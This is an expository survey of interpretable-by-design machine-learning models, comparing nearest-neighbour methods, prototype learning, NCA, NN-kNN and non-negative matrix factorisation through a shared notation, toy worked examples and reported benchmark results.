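# Interpretable-by-design neural building blocks: accuracy and readability in nearest neighbours, matrix factorisation and MLPs

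## Three models and the task they share

A machine-learning model is interpretable by design when a person can follow its computation without a second model to explain it. Nearest-neighbour prediction is perhaps the simplest example. It finds the most similar stored case and copies its label. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), another example, describes each case as a sum of learned parts. Both often predict less accurately than the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of neural network whose learned weights are hard to interpret. *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (Vogel, 2023) combines NMF with neural network training in a layer called the Predictive Factorized Coupling (PFC) block, which is intended to be both accurate and readable.

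### Learning from labelled examples

All these models use labelled examples to predict labels for new inputs. An example might pair the pixel values of a scanned digit with the digit it shows, or a row of medical measurements with a diagnosis. The person relying on the model also wants to be able to explain its predictions.

In a toy problem small enough to work through by hand, images have two pixels, each dark (0) or lit (1). Of the three examples, (1,0) and (0,1) belong to the class "one lit", and (1,1) belongs to the class "both lit".

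The examples a model learns from are its training set. For most models, learning means adjusting numbers called weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. Vogel uses squared error throughout, which is the average of the squared differences between predictions and targets. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how steeply the loss rises or falls when that weight increases slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient in a network with several layers. It works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, multiplying slopes.

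Backpropagation needs every step of the computation to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a tiny change in the output, at a definite rate. Nearest-neighbour prediction does not meet this requirement. As an input moves gradually from (1,0) to (1,1), the prediction stays at "one lit" until the second pixel reaches 0.5, then flips to "both lit". The slope is zero on both sides of the flip and undefined at the flip, so a gradient cannot show how to move the stored examples to improve the prediction. Vogel notes that the method therefore cannot be used as a layer inside a larger trained network.

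A model with a low loss on its training set may still predict poorly on new examples. A nearest-neighbour predictor that copies the label of the single closest example labels its own training set perfectly, as long as no two identical inputs carry different labels, because each example is its own nearest neighbour. Researchers therefore hold back a test set that they don't use in training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes generalisation error as the gap between performance on the two sets. A model overfits when that gap is wide because it has fitted chance patterns in the training examples. Researchers often use a third portion, the validation set, to make decisions during training. Vogel held back 15% of his training data this way and stopped training when the loss on that portion no longer improved.

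A model can be accurate on test data and still lead to harmful decisions. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was correct in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. The pattern would also have held in a test set drawn from the same records. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthmatics less of the care that had lowered their risk. Someone who could read the model might have caught this problem.

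### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

One way to find out why a model predicted something is to restrict the model, before training, to forms that a person can follow. The alternative is to train whichever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, commonly by fitting a simpler model to imitate the original.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that imitates a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, with no sign of which. It can also match the model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age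 and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with. An explanation that attributes the predictions to race could match most of them, even though the model never used race.

This argument shows that post-hoc explanations are fallible, but not that they are useless. Lipton points out that people mostly explain their own decisions this way, without access to the mechanism in their brains, and that these explanations can still be informative. But Rudin's objection is hard to answer for someone who has to vouch for a particular prediction.

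In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define inherent interpretability through a list of conditions. They work at Guide Labs, which builds such models, so they have an interest in the definition, but it is useful. Their first condition, "nativeness", requires that the variables named in an explanation belong to the computation that produces the output. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect some concept in a network's internal activity, fails this condition because it can pick up information that the network carries but never uses. Another condition requires the description attached to a variable to be accurate. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so the label misleads even though the model does compute with the variable. NMF can fail in the same way, because a person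 looking at one of its learned parts can misjudge what it stands for, even though the parts are used in the computation by construction.

The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp. Sokol and Vogt observe that interpretability by design has no widely accepted definition and depends on where people use the model. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of logistic regression, a standard "readable" model whose coefficients mean little to most people until someone converts them into odds ratios after training. Lipton suggests that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. It seems safest to treat "interpretable by design" as a claim about a model of a certain size, read for a certain purpose. Researchers disagree about whether the restriction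 has to reduce accuracy, and Rudin calls the belief that it must a myth.

### One notation for three models

Nearest neighbours, NMF and the MLP look unrelated, but Vogel writes them with the same matrices, which makes it much easier to see where they part ways. Represent the label as a vector $y$ with one entry per class, so that "one lit" is (1,0) and "both lit" is (0,1), and stack it on top of the input $x$. Stack the weights in the same way, with a label part $W_y$ above an input part $W_x$. Then

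$$\hat{y} = W_y h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{x} = W_x h$$

The vector $h$, called the code, has one number for each column of the weights, giving how strongly that column contributes for this input. Multiplying the label part of the weights by $h$ gives the prediction, $\hat{y}$, and multiplying the input part by $h$ gives a reconstruction of the input, $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error is the distance between $\hat{x}$ and the real input. The models differ in where the columns come from and how they compute $h$.

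For the single-neighbour version of nearest-neighbour prediction (1-NN), the columns are the training examples themselves. With the toy data,

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where the top two rows hold the labels and the bottom two hold the pixels. Take a new image (0.9, 0.2). Its squared distances from the three stored images are 0.05, 1.45 and 0.65, so the first one wins and $h$ is (1,0,0), a single 1 that picks out the first column. The prediction is "one lit". The reconstruction is the stored image (1,0), which is to say the example that the new image was closest to.

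NMF lets each entry of the code $h$ be any non-negative number and learns the columns, now called basis vectors. An algorithm searches for the values that minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x - W_x h \rVert^2$. The toy images need only two basis vectors, (1,0) and (0,1). The image (1,1) then has the code (1,1), and (0.9, 0.2) has the code (0.9, 0.2), with exact reconstructions in both cases. Because nothing in the sum is negative, no part can cancel another, so it is natural to read the basis vectors as pieces of an image.

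With these two parts, no $W_y$ classifies all three toy images correctly. Each part on its own has to give "one lit" a higher score than "both lit", and adding the two parts' scores makes the gap larger, so (1,1) is also classified as "one lit". Ordinary NMF fits its parts to the inputs alone, so parts that rebuild an image perfectly can still be the wrong ones for telling the classes apart.

In an MLP the calculation runs in the opposite direction. The code comes straight from the input:

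$$h = \sigma(W_x^\top x + b)$$

Here $b$ is a vector of constants and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As before, a second linear step turns $h$ into the prediction, usually with its own constants. Computing $h$ requires no search, and every step is differentiable, or close enough to differentiable for backpropagation.

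Two hidden units are enough for the toy problem. If both columns of $W_x$ are (1,1) and $b$ is (0, −1), the first unit holds the number of lit pixels and the second holds that number minus one, or zero if that is negative. The images (1,0) and (0,1) both get the code (1,0), and (1,1) gets (2,1). If the score for "one lit" is the first entry minus twice the second, and the score for "both lit" is the second entry, all three predictions are exactly right. But the reconstruction $W_x h$ is wrong. For the image (1,0) it is (1,1), which is a different image from a different class, and for (1,1) it is (3,3). No decoder could recover every image from its code, because (1,0) and (0,1) share one. Nothing in the training of an ordinary MLP discourages it from discarding which pixel was lit, since the loss depends only on the label, and doing so may even help it predict the label.

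### What there is to read

A person who asks why a model made a prediction may want any of three things, and a model can be interpretable in one of these respects but not another.

The weights are what the model has learned overall. A column of $W_x$ has the same shape as an input, so for image data one can display it as a picture. Lipton calls this decomposability, where each part of the model has its own intuitive meaning. He warns that even simple weights can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age or poor immunity.

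The code records which columns the model used for a single input image and how much of each. For nearest neighbours, this is almost a complete explanation of the prediction. *Methods Overview* treats a nearest-neighbour image classifier's prediction as fully explained by the few similar images it retrieved.

The route is the sequence of operations from input to output. In the strictest sense of transparency, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person could carry out every calculation by hand in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this standard, and limits the depth of its decision trees to meet it. None of the three models comes close to meeting it on real images. An MLP with 300 hidden units, the smallest that Vogel used for image classification, needs 235,200 multiplications in its first layer to process an image of 28 × 28 pixels. A nearest-neighbour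 predictor that stores 60,000 such images has to compare the input with 47 million numbers.

Yet most people would find the nearest-neighbour prediction easier to explain, even though it involves about two hundred times as many numbers. All its comparisons are of the same kind, and a reader can look at the winning image and judge whether it resembles the input. NMF also allows a simple check, which an ordinary MLP does not. The search for $h$ may take many steps, but a reader can check the result without following them, by multiplying $W_x$ by $h$ and comparing the product with the input image. A good reconstruction shows that the code describes the input, although it doesn't prove that the label is right, as the toy example showed.

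Being able to read a model is also different from explaining it to someone. *GFGE* (2026), which attempts to unify the field's definitions, separates what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand. It notes that even with an intrinsically interpretable model, someone must communicate the relevant result.

### The datasets, and what counts as small

This research repeatedly uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, in ten classes. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) introduced a drop-in replacement of the same name, which keeps the format and the split into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images but shows clothing and other fashion products. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The models here take each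 image as a single list of numbers, 784 for the first two datasets and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, where each pixel has three colour values.

By current standards all of these are small. Xiao attributes MNIST's popularity to its size, which lets researchers try out an algorithm quickly. Other small datasets are tables with far fewer entries, some with only about a hundred rows. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) tests neural networks supplied with human-readable rules on two datasets of intermediate size, one of 3,190 short DNA sequences and the other of 48,842 census records. For comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained a language model designed to be interpretable on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Vogel ran all his experiments on a single graphics card and says he does not know how his results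 will scale.

The size of the test set matters too, because a small one measures accuracy less precisely. With 10,000 test images, one more mistake lowers the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and a score near 98% has a standard error of about 0.14 points from the random choice of images. If the test set is 30 rows held back from a 100-row table, one mistake lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, so two models several points apart may differ by one or two cases.

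## Fitting, reading and improving nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour predictor needs no training beyond storing its examples, but its builder still has to choose how to scale the features, how to measure distance and how many neighbours to consult. These choices determine which examples count as similar, so they affect both the predictor's accuracy and the explanation a reader gets.

### From stored examples to a prediction

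Scaling comes first because a distance adds up differences without regard to units. In a table that records age in years and income in pounds, a gap of £500 in income outweighs a gap of forty years in age. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) did this for all eleven datasets on which they trained k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifiers.

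The most common distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between feature values. City-block distance sums the absolute differences. For binary features, Hamming distance counts how many differ. None of these suits every problem. On images, for example, all three can give a large distance between a digit and the same digit shifted a few pixels to the right.

One usually chooses the number of neighbours, k, by cross-validation. This means splitting the training examples into, say, ten parts, predicting the labels in each part from the other nine, and keeping the k that gives the fewest mistakes. Raising k reduces the influence of mislabelled examples but also smooths over local detail. Bley and colleagues chose k this way and got values between 3 and 25.

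In the toy problem, both pixels already share a scale. The query (0.9, 0.2) is closest to (1,0), at a squared distance of 0.05, with (1,1) next at 0.65, so k = 1 gives "one lit". With k = 3, all three stored images vote on every query, so "one lit" always wins two to one, even for the stored image (1,1). With k = 2, the vote for this query is tied. Vogel suggests weighting each neighbour by its similarity to the query, with weights that add up to 1. If similarity is one divided by distance, the code $h$ becomes (0.78, 0, 0.22), and the prediction is 0.78 for "one lit" and 0.22 for "both lit". The reconstruction $W_x h$ is (1, 0.22), which is closer to the query than any stored image.

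Readers can interpret a prediction by looking at the cases with non-zero entries in $h$, along with their labels and distances. Neighbours with different labels suggest that the query lies near a class boundary. If even the closest case is much further from the query than training examples usually are from each other, the predictor has stored nothing like the query, and the predicted label deserves little trust. When a prediction is wrong, the retrieved cases still show what the predictor matched the query with.

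### How far to trust a neighbour's label

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, copying the nearest neighbour's label produces at most twice as many errors as the best possible predictor. The argument for two classes is short. Even the best predictor makes mistakes when identical inputs can carry different labels. Suppose that at some input the less common label occurs with probability $r$. The best predictor picks the more common label and errs with probability $r$. With unlimited data, the nearest stored example lies practically on top of the query, so its label and the query's true label are independent draws with the same odds. Copying fails when the draws differ, which has probability $2r(1-r)$. Averaging over all inputs gives

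$$R_{\text{1-NN}} \le 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the error rate of the best predictor. If that rate is 5%, 1-NN errs at most 9.5% of the time.

The 9.5% is a worst case, which occurs when every input has the same 5% of odd labels. If instead the label is a coin toss for one input in ten and certain for the rest, the best possible error rate is still 5%, and 1-NN matches it. Using more neighbours also narrows the gap. With 5% of odd labels everywhere, a vote among three neighbours lowers the error rate to about 5.7%.

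The guarantee does not hold for finite data because the nearest neighbour is then some distance away, where the odds may be different. The theorem doesn't specify how many examples would make that distance negligible, and the number can grow enormously with the number of features. If data is spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds 10% of the data needs sides of $0.1^{1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. That is 0.32 in two dimensions, 0.79 in ten and 0.997 in 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. With 784 features, the neighbourhood therefore covers 99.7% of the range of each one and is hardly local.

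The calculation overstates the problem for MNIST because real images are not spread evenly through the cube. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the space. Photographs are harder for k-NN. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) measured 33.9% accuracy for plain k-NN on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. A small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image, reached 68.9%.

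Even a few irrelevant features can make k-NN choose the wrong neighbour. Suppose the query and the stored toy images each have ten extra pixels filled with random values between 0 and 1. These add about 1.7 on average to each squared distance, but the amount varies from one stored image to the next. Without the extra pixels, the query is closer to (1,0) than to (1,1) by 0.60 in squared distance. With them, (1,1) is closer roughly a quarter of the time, and with a hundred, about 40% of the time. Ye and colleagues isolate this problem with a synthetic dataset, Zebra (a), which has 110 points and two features. The classes alternate in stripes along one feature, and the other is irrelevant. Plain k-NN fails to learn the pattern.

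A k-NN predictor also needs more memory and search time with every example it stores, which matters when it must predict quickly. Backpropagation cannot train it, so it cannot learn from its errors to ignore irrelevant features.

### What a retrieved case leaves out

k-NN has a strong claim to being readable, since the retrieved cases really do determine the label. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call this view overly simplistic. When each case has hundreds of features, the retrieved cases do not show which of those features mattered. The toy query shows the gap. The retrieved image (1,0) resembles the query in both pixels, and nothing about it indicates that only the second pixel decides the class.

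Barceló and colleagues study two kinds of explanation that would supply this information. An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. For the toy query with k = 1, the second pixel alone is a sufficient reason. As long as it stays at 0.2, (1,0) is closer than (1,1), so no value of the first pixel can produce "both lit". A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets a different label. Here, the second pixel has to rise from 0.2 to just over 0.5 to change the label.

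Such explanations can be compact on real images. In one example, Barceló and colleagues built a 1-NN classifier from black-and-white MNIST images of 4s and 9s and gave it a new image of a 4. Flipping 13 of the image's 784 pixels was enough to change the prediction to a 9, and those pixels lay where the shapes of the two digits differ.

Computing the explanations is another matter. Barceló and colleagues classify each task by whether its running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. "Hard" here means that no known algorithm avoids an explosive running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for every distance they consider, even with k = 1. The other tasks depend on the distance:

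- With Euclidean distance, finding the nearest counterfactual and checking whether a given set of features is sufficient are both manageable for any fixed k, although the time rises steeply as k grows.
- With city-block or Hamming distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is hard even for k = 1. Checking a set of features is easy for k = 1 and hard from k = 3 upwards.

A builder who picks city-block distance and k = 5 because they score best in cross-validation may therefore also be choosing a model whose feature explanations nobody can reliably verify. These are worst-case results, and explanations are easier to compute in practice. On a laptop, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for 1-NN classifiers with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored points, typically within two minutes. They did not run experiments with larger k.

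Bley and colleagues take a cheaper route, which gives each feature a score instead of a guarantee. They rewrite a two-class k-NN classifier as a three-layer network with exactly the same decision boundary. The first layer has one unit for each pair of stored examples from opposite classes, $u_i$ and $u_j$, and computes

$$z_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j)^\top\left(x - \tfrac{u_i+u_j}{2}\right)$$

This equals the squared distance from $x$ to $u_j$ minus the squared distance to $u_i$, so it is positive when $x$ is closer to $u_i$ than to $u_j$. The next two layers pick out the value for the pair of neighbours that decides the vote. For k = 1, that pair is the nearest example from each class.

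For the toy query, the pair is (1,0) and (1,1), and $z$ is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. The two images differ only in the second pixel, so the first pixel contributes nothing and the second contributes all 0.60. The scores therefore agree with the sufficient reason. In general, Bley and colleagues average over several neighbours around the deciding pair and pass the result back to the features, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

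Bley and colleagues tested the scores by removing features in order of claimed importance and recording how soon the predicted class flipped. Their method did better than two general-purpose explanation methods on nine of the eleven datasets. The widest gap was on chest X-rays, where it scored 0.189 and SHAP scored 0.850, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower is better. SHAP is slow, and they allowed it only ten random removal sequences per explanation, so more sequences might have narrowed the gap. The scores also depend on settings that they chose by experiment. Although the rewritten network is exact, the attribution is still a post-hoc explanation, which many people would have said the model did not need.

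### Replacing the examples with prototypes

Discarding stored examples that never affect a prediction can reduce the computation needed for search. Learning vector quantisation (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1988, instead replaces the examples with a small number of prototypes that move during training. Each prototype has a class label, and a new input takes the label of the closest one. In the original procedure, each training example moves its closest prototype a small step, towards the example if their labels agree and away from it if they don't. One drawback of LVQ is that deleting a training example no longer removes its influence, as it would if the examples themselves were stored.

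The toy problem needs only one prototype per class. The points (0.5, 0.5) for "one lit" and (1, 1) for "both lit" classify all three images correctly. But (0.5, 0.5) is a uniformly grey image that looks like neither of the images it represents, so a prototype can be a poor example of the data even when it has the same format.

Kohonen's update rule was a heuristic, with no loss function behind it. Generalised LVQ supplies one. For each training example, let $d^+$ be the squared distance to the closest prototype with the right label and $d^-$ the squared distance to the closest one with a wrong label. Training then minimises a sum over examples of

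$$\mu = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

or of an increasing function of it. The value lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the prediction is correct. For the toy query, $d^+$ is 0.25 and $d^-$ is 0.65, so $\mu$ is −0.44. The predicted label still jumps at the boundary between classes, but the distances change smoothly as the prototypes move. The loss therefore has a usable gradient almost everywhere.

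Fully differentiable versions of LVQ that could serve as building blocks for larger networks already existed in 2023, when Vogel wrote that he was not aware of one. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) describes how to put LVQ on top of other layers and train everything together. It also points out that the squared distance from $x$ to a prototype $w$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2 - 2w^\top x + \lVert w\rVert^2$, so computing the distances to all prototypes amounts to an ordinary linear layer with an unusual constant term. *Activation Functions for Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (2019) also treats the method as a multilayer network with a differentiable cost. The 2018 paper, however, contained no experiments and mostly used LVQ as a final classification layer, a narrower role than the one Vogel had in mind.

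*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) reports the accuracy of several LVQ variants on MNIST. Generalised LVQ reached 83% with one prototype per digit and 95% with 128. A variant that also learns a matrix for measuring distance reached 88% with one prototype and 93% with 49. The most accurate variant replaces each prototype point with a flat surface spanned by 12 learned directions, so one prototype can cover a family of related shapes. It reached 95% with one prototype per digit and 97% with ten. A small convolutional network reached 99%.

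Those prototypes could take values outside the range of real pixels, and Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues warn that this may make them unreadable. Keeping them within the range lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which seems a small loss for anyone who intends to look at the prototypes.

### Learning the distance

The other option is to keep the stored examples and learn how to compare them. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), which Goldberger and colleagues introduced in 2004, learns a matrix $A$ and measures distance after multiplying every input by it. It also replaces the hard choice of neighbour with a soft one. Stored example $i$ gets the weight

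$$h_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert Ax - Ax_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert Ax - Ax_j\rVert^2}}$$

and training adjusts $A$ so that, for each training example, as much weight as possible falls on other examples with the same label. Every step is differentiable.

If $A$ leaves the toy inputs unchanged, the query's code is (0.56, 0.14, 0.31), and "one lit" gets 0.69 of the weight. If $A$ doubles every coordinate, the code becomes (0.91, 0.00, 0.08). So the scale of $A$ plays the role of k, and the relative sizes of its entries determine which features count. The entries can be read as feature weights if $A$ only rescales each feature, but if $A$ mixes features, the reader has to interpret combinations of them.

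Large-margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which Weinberger and Saul described in full in 2009, also learns a linear map. Before training, it picks a few neighbours of the same class for each example. Training then pulls those neighbours closer and pushes examples of other classes away until they are further away than those neighbours by a fixed margin.

A linear map can remove the effect of irrelevant features when the same features are irrelevant everywhere. Ye and colleagues report 98.1% for NCA on Zebra (a), where shrinking the useless feature to zero solves the task. In their companion dataset, Zebra (b), the first feature determines the class when it is below 100, and the second feature determines it otherwise. NCA and LMNN both do poorly there because no single linear map can ignore one feature in half of the space and the other feature in the rest.

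Recent models for tables learn a more flexible comparison by first passing each row through a neural network. ModernNCA (Ye et al., 2024) replaces NCA's matrix with a network, and performed on par with CatBoost, a leading tree-based method, across 300 datasets. Its prediction is still a weighted average of stored labels, so a reader can list the rows behind it with their exact weights. TabR (Gorishniy et al., 2023) also retrieves similar rows, and outperformed tree-based methods on a benchmark known to favour trees. But it feeds the retrieved rows and their labels into further network layers, so a reader can see which rows it retrieved but not how much each one contributed to the prediction.

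### NN-kNN, step by step

Ye and colleagues designed NN-kNN, an extension of their 2024 model, to make every part of the k-NN procedure trainable while keeping the stored cases. It processes a query as follows.

1. It selects the stored cases for comparison. When there are too many to fit in memory, it samples them evenly from all classes.
2. On images or text, it passes the query and the cases through a feature extractor, which is a neural network without its final classification layer. On small tables it uses the raw features.
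3. It measures the difference between query and case on each feature separately.
4. It multiplies each difference by a feature weight and adds up the results to get a distance.
5. It compares the distance with the case's own activation radius. Cases well within their radius become active, and cases beyond it hardly contribute.
6. It multiplies each activation by a case weight, which says how much that case counts, and adds the result to the score of the case's class. The class with the highest score wins.

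Feature weights can differ from case to case, as Zebra (b) requires. A separate set for each case would need many parameters, so the model learns a few shared sets and how to mix them for each case.

The activation radius takes the place of k. Ye and colleagues compute the activation of case $c$ at distance $D$ as

$$\sigma\left(\frac{8}{B}(b_c - D) - 4\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

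where $b_c$ is the radius of the case and $B$ is its starting value, the average distance from a training case to its k-th nearest neighbour. Before training, an identical case has an activation of 0.98, one at half the radius has 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.02. A query far from everything activates almost nothing, whereas ordinary k-NN would still return k distant neighbours.

In the toy problem, each image is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour, so $B$ is 1. With absolute differences and equal feature weights, the query's distances to the three images are 0.3, 1.7 and 0.9. The activations are 0.83, 0.00 and 0.04, so "one lit" wins clearly. Backpropagation can then adjust the feature weights, the radii, the case weights and the feature extractor.

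The table gives Ye and colleagues' accuracies on small datasets, with their best reported NN-kNN setting in each row. The neural network in the last column has four hidden layers.

| Dataset | Rows | NN-kNN | 2024 version | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| Zebra (a) | 110 | 0.982 | 0.918 | 0.782 |
| Zebra (b) | 220 | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.673 |
| Wine | 178 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.836 |
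| Breast Cancer | 569 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Balance | 625 | 0.952 | 0.944 | 0.994 |
| Digits | 1,797 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.983 |

Some of these differences are tiny, such as the one-flower gap between NN-kNN and the network on Iris. Others are large but hard to interpret, because Ye and colleagues used the test data to choose k and the number of shared weight sets, and stopped training when test accuracy stopped improving. They acknowledge that a validation set would be more robust, but thought the small datasets couldn't be divided again. They used the same stopping rule for every model, so it may have inflated all the accuracies. Choosing the best of several settings gave NN-kNN a further advantage.

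On Wine, NN-kNN's accuracy depended heavily on the starting radius. It scored 97.2% when the radius came from the nearest neighbour, but no more than 84.3% when it came from the fifth-nearest, about the same as the network. The network's 83.6% also looks suspicious, because the documentation distributed with the Wine data lists 96.1% for plain 1-NN on standardised features. The network's score probably reflects how it was fitted more than how well neural networks can do. The Zebra results are better evidence, because Ye and colleagues designed NN-kNN to learn feature weights and found that it did. On Zebra (b), it learned one set of weights that ignored the first feature and another that ignored the second.

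On images, NN-kNN nearly matched the convolutional network when both learned their features from scratch, with 68.8% against 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 86.7% against 87.5% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Most of the improvement over plain k-NN seems to come from the features. Ordinary k-NN run on the trained convolutional network's features reached 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on SVHN, the latter slightly above NN-kNN. With the same frozen features, NN-kNN did worse than ordinary k-NN, at 58.5% and 75.0%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to comparing each query with only 500 sampled cases. The small sample is not an entirely convincing explanation, since raising it to 2,000 cases when NN-kNN and its features were trained jointly lowered accuracy on both datasets.

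The text experiments used sentences from film reviews. With five levels of sentiment, NN-kNN scored 36.8% and a recurrent network 37.6%. With only positive and negative labels, the best version of NN-kNN scored 78.5%, the recurrent network 77.6%, and ordinary k-NN on the network's features 78.2%. The two-label test set has 1,821 sentences, so each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, and these differences are too small to show which model is more accurate.

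### Neighbours in a learned feature space

An NN-kNN explanation consists of the stored cases with the highest activations. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the top case was "I loved this film", with an activation of 0.47. The next was a sarcastic negative review, at 0.17. These cases helped produce the prediction, unlike examples retrieved afterwards to justify a network's answer. But the explanation leaves out less active cases that also contribute, and Ye and colleagues describe images that the model classified correctly even though the most active cases belonged to another class. They had not yet formally tested whether the explanations are interpretable, and it would take experiments with users to find out whether retrieved examples help people judge a model.

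When distance is a sum over pixels, a reader can compare the query with the retrieved image and see roughly why they are close. Another, more basic loss is that the reader can't do this when distance is a sum over 128 features from a neural network. The retrieved image is still the one the model used, but it matched on features that nobody has described. The two images may show the same kind of animal, or they may share a background, and the reader will tend to assume whatever similarity is easiest to see.

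ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*, is the best-known attempt to make such matches more specific. It compares small regions of an image with learned prototypes in the feature space of a convolutional network, and a final linear layer combines the similarity scores. During training, it periodically replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training image of the same class, so each prototype can be shown as part of a real image. For a photograph of a bird, the explanation might be that its head looks like the head of a bird in a particular training image.

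Hoffmann and colleagues challenged this in 2021. By altering photographs too slightly for people to notice, they made a prototype of a bird's head respond most strongly to a bird's belly. They also showed that JPEG compression, which people barely see, can substantially change the similarity scores when it is correlated with the classes in the training data. The prototype is part of the model's computation, so the explanation isn't an imitation of the model. But "looks like" describes a human judgement of similarity, which the model's measure may not match.

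Another approach is to learn prototypes in a compressed space and turn them back into images. Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024), in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. They ran LVQ on the compressed MNIST digits and used the second half of the autoencoder to turn the prototypes into images. With only five numbers per image, the method separated 0s from 1s with 99.5% accuracy and 2s from 3s with 94.9%, and the decoded prototypes looked like plausible digits.

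The results were less clear when a class contained two digits. With one prototype per class, the model separated 0s and 1s from 2s and 3s with 91.5% accuracy, but each decoded prototype looked like two overlaid digits, much like the grey image in the toy problem. With two prototypes per class, the individual digits appeared, even though the labels had never distinguished them. Accuracy rose only to 92.9%, which on its own would be little reason to prefer the readable version.

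Decoding a prototype shows what it stands for, but not how the model measures distance from it. Veen and colleagues do not settle how distances in the compressed space relate to distances between the decoded images. Two images that look alike after decoding could still be far apart in the compressed space, where the classifier compares them.

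## Fitting and reading a non-negative matrix factorisation

A prototype has to represent a whole input, so a single prototype for "one lit" came out as a grey image. NMF learns pieces of inputs and rebuilds each input by adding pieces. Pentti Paatero and Unto Tapper introduced it in 1994 as "positive matrix factorisation". *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces its early use to chemistry and remote sensing, where researchers wanted to know which pure substances had produced a mixed measurement. It became widely known in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung used it to pick out noses and mouths in photographs of faces.

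### The objective and its updates

Let $V$ be a matrix with one training input per column. NMF approximates it by a product $WH$. The columns of $W$ are the basis vectors (the $W_x$ of the earlier notation, since labels play no part yet), and each column of $H$ is the code for one input. With squared error, fitting means solving

$$\min_{W,H}\ \lVert V - WH\rVert^2 \quad \text{with every entry of } W \text{ and } H \text{ at least } 0$$

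For a fixed $W$, this problem is convex in $H$, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The same holds for $W$ when $H$ is fixed. The problem is not convex in both together, and no known algorithm reliably finds the best pair in reasonable time. Fitting procedures therefore improve $H$ with $W$ fixed, then $W$ with $H$ fixed, and repeat until the error stops falling.

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give updates that multiply each entry by a ratio:

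$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^\top V}{W^\top W H}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{V H^\top}{W H H^\top}$$

The multiplication $\odot$ and the division are both entrywise. In the first ratio, the numerator measures each basis vector's overlap with the input, and the denominator measures its overlap with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too much of a basis vector, the ratio is below 1 and the corresponding entry shrinks. Entries that start non-negative stay non-negative.

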